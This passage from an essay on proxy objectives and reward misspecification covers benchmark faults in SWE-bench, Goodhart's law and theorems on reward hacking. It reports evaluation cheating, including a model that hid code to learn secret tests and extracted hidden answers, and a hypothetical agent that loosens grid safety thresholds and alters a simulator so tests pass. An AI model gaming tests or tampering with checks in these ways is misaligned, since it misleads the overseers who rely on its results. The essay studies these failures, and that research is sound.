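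Even a correct estimate of risk under equal care may not be enough to decide whom to admit. One patient might have a 30% risk of death at home and 28% in hospital, while another has a 15% risk at home and 3% in hospital. A ranking by risk at home puts the first patient ahead, but admission would lower the second patient's risk by 12 percentage points and the first's by only 2. The hospital therefore needs to predict each patient's risk both at home and in hospital. The programme for patients with complex needs has the same problem, even with the new label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but counting chronic conditions cannot show whether they do.

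### Tests of coding ability

People also rely on stand-ins when they score a finished AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for marking the answers, and its users treat the score as a measure of some ability. SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is meant to measure how well a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of twelve public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the fault is gone and others to check that everything else still works. The problem counts as solved only if the model's fix passes all of them.

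OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct fixes. It asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure, and AI companies widely adopted it.

In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

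Most of these tests could reject a correct fix because it differed from the original programmer's. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a model that repairs the fault with a function of another name fails before the tests have checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Models often repaired that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

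OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If a model that knows only what the description contains can't solve any of the 82, its highest possible score is about 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, and progress had slowed. The tests may have caused at least some of that slowdown.

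A model can pass a faulty test if its training data included the original fix, which is possible because the projects are public. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of some fixes or descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's later release notes. A higher score could therefore reflect more memorization of these projects rather than better programming.

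The news site The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because leaked solutions can make rivals' models look better. That is a reason for an outside audit, but anyone can check the problem with "get_annotation" in the public code, regardless of OpenAI's motives.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for a public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the change as giving a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. The public part of the benchmark has 731 problems in several programming languages, and the share solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

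In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious problem and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the other 445 problems in the same way, so the true number could be higher.

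Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demanded particular details and descriptions that left out what the tests required. Other descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and other tests accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI says much of this happened because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to make them accept other correct solutions.

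If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed broken problems making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The tests may have been lax, or the model may have guessed what they required or already seen the answers. Faulty tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the score alone doesn't show which.

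### When a stand-in is good enough

Every measurement uses a stand-in, so one could object that all this asks too much. Passi and Barocas accept that translating an aim into a measurable target is "always imperfect; always partial", and Tal makes the same point about the best clocks. A second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom, but no laboratory has such an atom. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the definition. For example, they vary the density of the atoms in the clock and calculate what its frequency would be at zero density. They also report how uncertain the resulting correction is.

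Tal concludes that a stand-in succeeds when its relationship to the target is stable and well enough known, even if the two are never identical. By this sensible standard, the same label can be good for one purpose and bad for another. An insurer budgeting for next year's bills can use predicted cost, because cost is what it needs to predict. Cost fails as a label for choosing patients because its relationship to illness differs between Black and white patients.

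An easy first check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. Designers imagine a model that predicts its label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still miss sick patients who get little care, and one that predicted pneumonia deaths perfectly would still lead hospitals to send asthma patients home. Designers have to know enough about hospitals to think of these problems.

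If the records contain several possible labels, designers can train a model on one and see how well it predicts the rest, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. They should do this separately for each group, as the hospital experiments show. Across all patients, the model trained on cost predicted chronic conditions reasonably well, and the researchers saw the problem only when they compared Black and white patients. The labels should also have different weaknesses. Total cost and doctor's visits both depend on access to care, so agreement between them would prove little. Blood pressure at a given risk score is better evidence, though a patient who never visits a clinic won't have a reading either.

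Designers can also calculate how wrong a label would have to be to change a decision. Suppose one place is left in the programme, and the tool predicts a cost of $8,000 for a white patient and $7,000 for a Black patient. If the health system spends 12.5% less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, the two are equally ill. If the gap is larger, the Black patient is sicker. A hospital could therefore trust the ranking of these two patients if it could show that the gap was no more than 5%, but not if the gap was 20%, as in the simplified example above.

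Researchers sometimes test a correction on artificial data, where they know the true outcome because they created it. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this can lead to overconfidence, since researchers often build into the data exactly the fault their method is designed to remove.

For a test such as SWE-bench, the most direct check is for experts to mark the answers independently, including both those that passed and those that failed. The February audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it could readily find tests that reject correct fixes but was likely to miss tests that accept bad ones. In the July audit, lax tests were the fault that engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. Expert review is expensive and can fail too, as it did when three engineers checked each problem for SWE-bench Verified.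 A proxy that passes every check may also become less reliable once designers train a system to score well on it.

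## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race, but it went round in circles collecting bonus items. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the boat as a standard example of reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective but fails the intended one.

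A program that maximises points in a boat-racing game can score well without racing well, even if points closely track racing skill among human players. Suppose each bonus item is worth 100 points and finishing a three-minute race is worth 3,000. A good player who collects 20 items and finishes scores 5,000, while a poor one who collects 5 and doesn't finish scores 500. But if three items in one corner of the course reappear every ten seconds, a boat that circles there for three minutes collects 54 of them and scores 5,400. The human scores didn't reveal this problem because no player had tried circling.

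This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse and colleagues trace the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

Optimising a proxy isn't always harmful. Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants a test, and each score is the applicant's ability plus a random error that varies as much as ability does. If both follow a bell curve, scores and ability have a correlation of about 0.71. Measured in standard deviations of ability, the top scorer will on average be about 4.6 above the mean score but only 2.3 above the mean ability. The score overstates that applicant's ability, but the employer still does much better than by picking someone at random. Random error alone makes a proxy less useful, but not harmful. Optimising a proxy does harm when the system can raise it in a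 way that does nothing for the goal, or that uses up something needed to achieve the goal.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the goal and the proxy compete for resources. In their model, a person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy includes fewer than $L$ of them. Resources are limited, so past some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. A machine then raises the proxy as far as it can.

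Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of users' engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Utility is the sum of the four, and a limit on the sum of their squares stands for users' finite attention and the space on the screen:

$$U=A+B+C+D,\qquad A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100$$

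Because the attributes are squared, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising $A$ from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of budget, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The designers tell the system to maximise $A+B$. They leave diversity and well-being out of this proxy because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

Suppose the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that $A = B$ and $C = D$ throughout as the system raises the proxy.

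| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy $A+B$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small increase in $A$ lowers $C$ by only a seventh as much, so the trade is good. When $A$ reaches 7, a small increase lowers $C$ by seven times as much, but the system still makes the trade because the proxy doesn't include $C$. The proxy and utility rise together up to a proxy score of 10, so designers who tested the system only in that range would find that the two always moved in the same direction.

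Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair as the proxy, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, utility ends at 14.1, only modestly below its starting value of 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large.

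One condition concerns trade-offs. For every level of utility $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The other condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If the trade-off condition holds, then for any $u$, any incomplete proxy that increases with each of its attributes, and any attribute it omits, full optimisation pushes utility to $u$ or below provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so there is no such guarantee if the trade-off condition fails.

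The recommender meets the trade-off condition but not the floor condition. Because −5 has the same square as 5, pushing well-being below zero would free no budget for revenue, so the attributes effectively stop at zero. Maximising $A+B$ therefore leaves $C$ and $D$ at zero and utility at 14.1.

The loss in utility can be unlimited. Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue $A$ and well-being $D$, with the limit $A^2+D\le100$ and no lower limit on $D$. Utility is $A+D$, but the system maximises the proxy $A$. With $A=10$, well-being is 0 and utility is 10. With $A=20$, well-being is −300 and utility is −280, and with $A=30$, utility is −770. The system never stops increasing $A$, because doing so always raises the proxy, so utility keeps falling without limit.

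The trade-off condition also matters. If the limit were $A+D\le100$, each extra unit of revenue would reduce well-being by exactly one unit, and the system could push well-being down forever without changing total utility. The theorem requires trade-offs that get progressively worse, either because people care less about each further unit of what they already have or because each further unit means giving up more of something else. Trade-offs in ordinary life are often like this. It's harder to know how far something can fall. The diversity of a feed can't fall below everybody seeing the same post, but people's health or their trust in one another could fall a long way.

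Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to change the proxy while the system runs. The other is to forbid the system to alter any attribute that the proxy leaves out. They show that under this second remedy, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But from the starting point in the table, no gain would be possible. With $C$ and $D$ fixed at 7, the limit leaves $A^2+B^2\le2$, and $A+B$ is already at its maximum of 2. The designers would avoid the fall to 14.1 but miss the rise to 20.

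### Nine imperfect rewards in four simulations

Agents trained on imperfect rewards don't always behave as badly as a perfect optimiser would. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, the treatment of diabetes and the video game Riverraid. In each, they defined a "true" reward, trained agents on an imperfect version of it, and scored the agents on both. They distinguish three kinds of misspecification.

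| Kind | Meaning | Example from traffic | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right aims with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong ontology | A different quantity stands in for the aim | Average speed in place of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | The right quantity, measured in too few places | Speed measured only near the slip road | 1 of 1 |

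Raising the average speed of traffic does not always shorten journey times. In the simulation, the agent was rewarded for average speed and controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges and everybody slows to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stands still and the others drive at 30, the average over all 21 cars is about 28.6, which is higher even though the waiting driver never completes the journey.

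Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks generally got a higher proxy reward, but the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. Longer training, finer control or better information often had a similar effect. With finer control of the cars, for example, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward dropped.

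In four of the five cases, the true reward held up as the networks grew, then dropped sharply at a certain size as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The drop is hard to predict by extending the trend from smaller networks, because they behaved acceptably right up to the switch.

Four proxies did not lower the true reward as networks grew, and one of them helps explain why. In Riverraid, a player flies a plane over a river and scores points partly by shooting enemies. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points anyway. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where nothing could hit it.) Another Riverraid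 proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Using larger networks with this proxy did not lower the true reward, but training for longer eventually did.

The results also depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient who can't afford insulin may well consider that a failure, but one with good insurance would probably consider it a success and treat lower medical risk as the true reward.

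Pan and colleagues also checked whether harm occurred only when the proxy was plainly bad. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent and found harm even where the correlation was clearly positive. But pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and the pair with a negative correlation, speed and journey time, was among the worst.

### Proxies that cannot be gamed

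It would be useful to have a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. Skalse and colleagues asked when one exists. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total true reward that policy $\pi$ expects to collect and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

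In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it gets 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the plan skips the kitchen.

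That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, and another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, with an average reward of 0.5 against 0, even though the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set of policies is rich enough. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the set contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set, and neither gives every policy the same total, then they must rank all the policies in the set in exactly the same order.

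The reason is similar to the algebra behind Abbeel and Ng's driving program. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards have weights that point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. An open set of policies contains every policy close enough to one already in it, so it allows such a change.

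The set of all policies that choose each action with a fixed probability in each state contains an open set. So does the set of policies that score within some margin of the best proxy score, however small the margin. The theorem therefore still applies if designers assume that training will find only policies that do well on the proxy.

If the set of policies is finite, however, such as those that never act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction by requiring that the policies differ in more than one direction. Suppose the only choices are to clean the attic never, half the time or always. Any reward must favour more cleaning, favour less, or rate all three equally. If the true reward favours more, an unhackable proxy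 must either copy that ranking or rate all three equally.

The theorem concerns what could go wrong, so a proxy fails the test if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not any training run would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a way to solve it and then abandon that for cleaner plates. They also say that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

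*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the recommender system in the table is hacking its reward only in the last row, where utility is below 16.

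### Whether full optimisation leads to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking are more embarrassing than dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argued in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) that this would change with very capable agents. Their argument covers objectives that score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about, so it doesn't apply to an objective that rewards an agent for copying human actions.

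Marklund and colleagues model a designer who has a true reward for every possible outcome and an agent that gets a proxy carrying some information about it. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the result with what two ignorant agents would do. The first acts without any information and is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second knows everything about the world but maximises a meaningless reward, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume the second outcome is much worse than the first, and count performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$, somewhere between the two, as catastrophic.

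Their main result is a lower limit on how much the proxy must tell the agent about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information in the proxy, in bits. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. $\bar V$ is the average true reward when the agent maximises a meaningless one, and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The term $d_{\text{KL}}$ grows as $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ falls relative to the threshold, and it is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome. The fraction in front is there because the agent can't reach most particular outcomes, so it needs a long list of safe ones to be sure of finding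 one it can attain.

With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.001$, the last term is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a billion, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte). A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 billion such answers.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with far larger numbers. A coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid this trick, but there would be too many others to list. The researchers suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and that the list might need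 millions or billions of outcomes. However, the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. This comes to terabytes only if the chance of hitting a safe outcome at random is as small as the chance of guessing trillions of coin tosses correctly.

The strongest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. This is close to the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem, that every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, and the same objection applies. People's preferences are highly structured, and an agent that knows a blackout in Leeds is bad has good reason to expect that one in York would be bad too.

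Marklund and colleagues address this difficulty by proving a second version, in which outcomes are grouped and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The limit then depends on the chance of attaining a group, which could be much higher. They argue that it often isn't much higher, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. The result depends heavily on this claim. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one in a million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the fraction in front of the formula is a million. If they are independent, the agent can attain at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the fraction is about 1.6. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere in between, and the paper gives no evidence about where.

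I read the result as a clear account of one way an extremely capable agent could do great harm, and of the conditions that this would require. It doesn't show that any system people are likely to build would meet those conditions. The agent in the model also maximises its proxy exactly, which no trained system does.

### Specification gaming by current models

Language models now game their tests often enough to spoil some measurements. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used its set of software tasks to try to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

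METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

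| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as incapable of tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets past the tests, and leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals.

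There are also reasons for caution about the cheating rate. METR thinks it depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. The cheating was also observed in a test, which doesn't show that the same tricks earned rewards during training, though that would be one natural explanation.

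Marklund and colleagues compare their story about the altered simulator with recent reports of coding agents that modify the tests their code has to pass. They cite ImpossibleBench, a 2026 benchmark that measures how readily language models exploit test cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts such behaviour by what the model exploits. At the mildest level, a model exploits surface features that raters tend to like, such as length or flattery. It may also invent a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer it guessed, or exploit the weaknesses of another model acting as judge. At the most serious level, it interferes with the tests or tools. Attempts to extract a hidden answer seem to belong at this level.

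Wang and colleagues attribute all of this to compression. A reward reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so a sound proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. If the fabricated one is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it. They hypothesise that the problem will get worse as models become more capable, which is consistent with the experiments of Pan and colleagues.

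METR found it reassuring that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported other bad behaviour while using the model internally. METR credits this partly to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the chain of thought would become another measure turned into a target, and the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. For this reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour.

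### When a rough proxy still helps

Rough proxies arguably work well most of the time. Schools set exams and shops count sales, usually without disastrous results. In the recommender example, optimising half of what the designers cared about raised utility by a quarter before it did any harm. With four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward.

Theory supports this objection up to a point. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy can help even if it carries very little information about the true reward, provided the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. For any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than an uninformed one at some level of optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' law. It establishes that a suitable level exists but doesn't give designers a way to find it.

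Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, come closer to a usable rule. Suppose a system starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. If the new policy raises the average proxy reward by $g$, they show that

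$$\text{gain in true reward}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. Take a correlation of 0.8. A cautious policy with $g=0.5$ and $\chi^2=0.29$ is certain to raise the true reward by at least 0.28. A bolder one with $g=1$ and $\chi^2=10$ doubles the gain in the proxy, but the guarantee falls to −1, so the true reward might drop by a whole standard deviation.

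The rule applies only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy wouldn't sometimes do. For other behaviour, the correlation gives no information about the true reward. The boat's circling is an example, since none of the human players drove like that. Designers also need to know $r$, or at least have a safe guess at it, and they can't work it out from the proxy alone.

A rough proxy can therefore be worth optimising, as the objection says, but designers still have to know when to stop. In the recommender example, the best point to stop is when the proxy reaches 10. The proxy keeps rising past that point to 14.1, so a chart of revenue and engagement shows continued improvement while the system is doing damage.

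Pan and colleagues tried to detect such damage without measuring the true reward. They compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. They tested three detectors on five sets of agents. The best detector for each set ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But no detector was best on every set, and each scored below 60% on at least one.

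The recommender's designers could instead measure diversity and well-being directly from time to time. Well-being was left out of the proxy because surveying users about every recommendation is too slow and expensive, but a survey every few months might be enough to show that well-being was falling. Periodic measurement would work if the system changes gradually, as it does in the table. It would work less well for the cars on the slip road, where a somewhat larger network was enough to turn an acceptable policy into a bad one.

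## Can the right specification be written in advance?

The recommender system did damage because its designers left diversity and well-being out of the objective. One response is to add them, with the right weights, before training starts. There is a four-premise argument that designers can't do this reliably, at least for tasks in the open world.

1. *Foresight.* Designers cannot foresee every circumstance that will affect whether the system behaves well.
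2. *Expression.* Some of what matters to designers they cannot measure, or cannot express in the form from which the system learns.
3. *Gap-filling.* Where the specification leaves something out, the system will not fill the gap as the designers would have wanted.
4. *Stakes.* The system will meet some of these gaps in use, and some of the resulting mistakes will be serious.

If all four are true, a specification fixed beforehand will be wrong somewhere that matters. Foresight and expression are separate sources of gaps, so the argument still holds if one of those two premises is false. It fails without the premise about gap-filling or the one about stakes, because a gap does no harm if the system happens to do the right thing there or if the situation never comes up.

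### Why contracts are incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would settle what each side owes in every possible situation. Economists have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write one. Suppose a buyer promises a grower $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The buyer presumably wouldn't insist on delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or expect to pay for rotten peas, but the promise states neither exception.

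Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons why contracts have gaps and find a parallel for each in the design of rewards.

| Why something is missing | Contract for peas | Specification for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | A hurricane | A toddler who climbs on the counter |
| Working it out costs too much | A strike at the port | A power cut halfway through a recipe |
| Nobody can describe or verify it | Whether the peas taste fresh | Whether guests feel comfortable near the robot |
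| The designers or parties expect to know more later | Next year's price | Weights that designers will adjust after a trial |
| Somebody else will settle it | A judge rules on a late delivery | The owner chooses between speed and quiet |
| Somebody gains by leaving it out | A grower who expects a poor crop doesn't bring up quality | Designers hide which images are simulated, so that the robot also copes with real ones |

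The parallel is weakest in the bottom row, as the two researchers admit, because designers don't bargain with a robot over its reward.

Leaving a gap in a specification can be rational. Suppose that properly specifying how robots should handle power cuts would cost the designers $5,000, and that without it each robot ruins a $20 meal once a year. With ten robots in use, the loss is $200 a year and the gap is hardly worth closing, but with 100,000 robots the loss is $2 million a year.

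Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The comparison with contracts supports the view that designers can't foresee every situation or express everything they want. But people buy goods every day under incomplete contracts, mostly without trouble, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain by the law and custom that supply the missing terms. A cleaner who charges by the room knows not to save time by throwing out the furniture. An agent rewarded for each clean room doesn't know this unless somebody builds it in or the agent learns it. The analogy therefore suggests that how much trouble an incomplete specification causes depends on whether the system can fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into systems that fill them as people do.

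### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Designers may know exactly what they want and still be unable to express it as a Markov reward, the usual kind of reward function. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, so earlier events affect it only if the state records them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed this way.

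Suppose a robot cooks lunch and dinner, each with either fish or beans, and its owner wants fish at exactly one of the two meals. The state records only which meal it is. Let $L_f$ and $L_b$ be the rewards for fish and beans at lunch, and $D_f$ and $D_b$ the rewards at dinner. The two acceptable plans score $L_f+D_b$ and $L_b+D_f$, and the two unacceptable ones score $L_f+D_f$ and $L_b+D_b$. But

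$$(L_f+D_b)+(L_b+D_f)=(L_f+D_f)+(L_b+D_b)$$

If each acceptable plan beat each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right, but no choice of the four numbers makes it larger. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, and another in which a robot on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one.

The designers can fix the menu by including what the robot served at lunch in the dinner state and giving a reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on the features, but recording more history multiplies the number of states. A month of dinners with two options each has $2^{30}$ possible histories, over a billion. Designers can replace all of these with a count from 0 to 30, but only if they already know that the number of fish dinners is all that matters.

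Rewards can express more tasks if near-optimal behaviour is acceptable. Suppose the owner wants fish for at least one of two meals. No reward can make all three acceptable plans tie for the best score, because beans at both meals would then tie as well. But a reward of 1 for every fish meal gives the acceptable plans scores of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0, which is enough if the owner only needs every acceptable plan to beat every unacceptable one.

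Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Suppose a cook considers fish at every lunch and beans at every dinner just as good as the reverse. Fish at both meals is better than either, and beans at both is worse. In a house with one lunch for each dinner, fish must earn the same bonus at both meals. In a café that serves two lunches for each dinner, fish at dinner must earn twice the bonus of fish at lunch. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work can't choose the right bonuses.

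These results show that inexpressible tasks exist. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but no general conditions for when a task is expressible. It examines three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those in which risk matters. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible. Because nobody had wanted those random tasks done, the experiment doesn't show how often real designers run into the problem. If an environment is finite and the designers know it fully, an efficient algorithm will find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. A more common obstacle is probably that some things, such as the guests' comfort, can't be measured.

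### Thirty experts and four numbers

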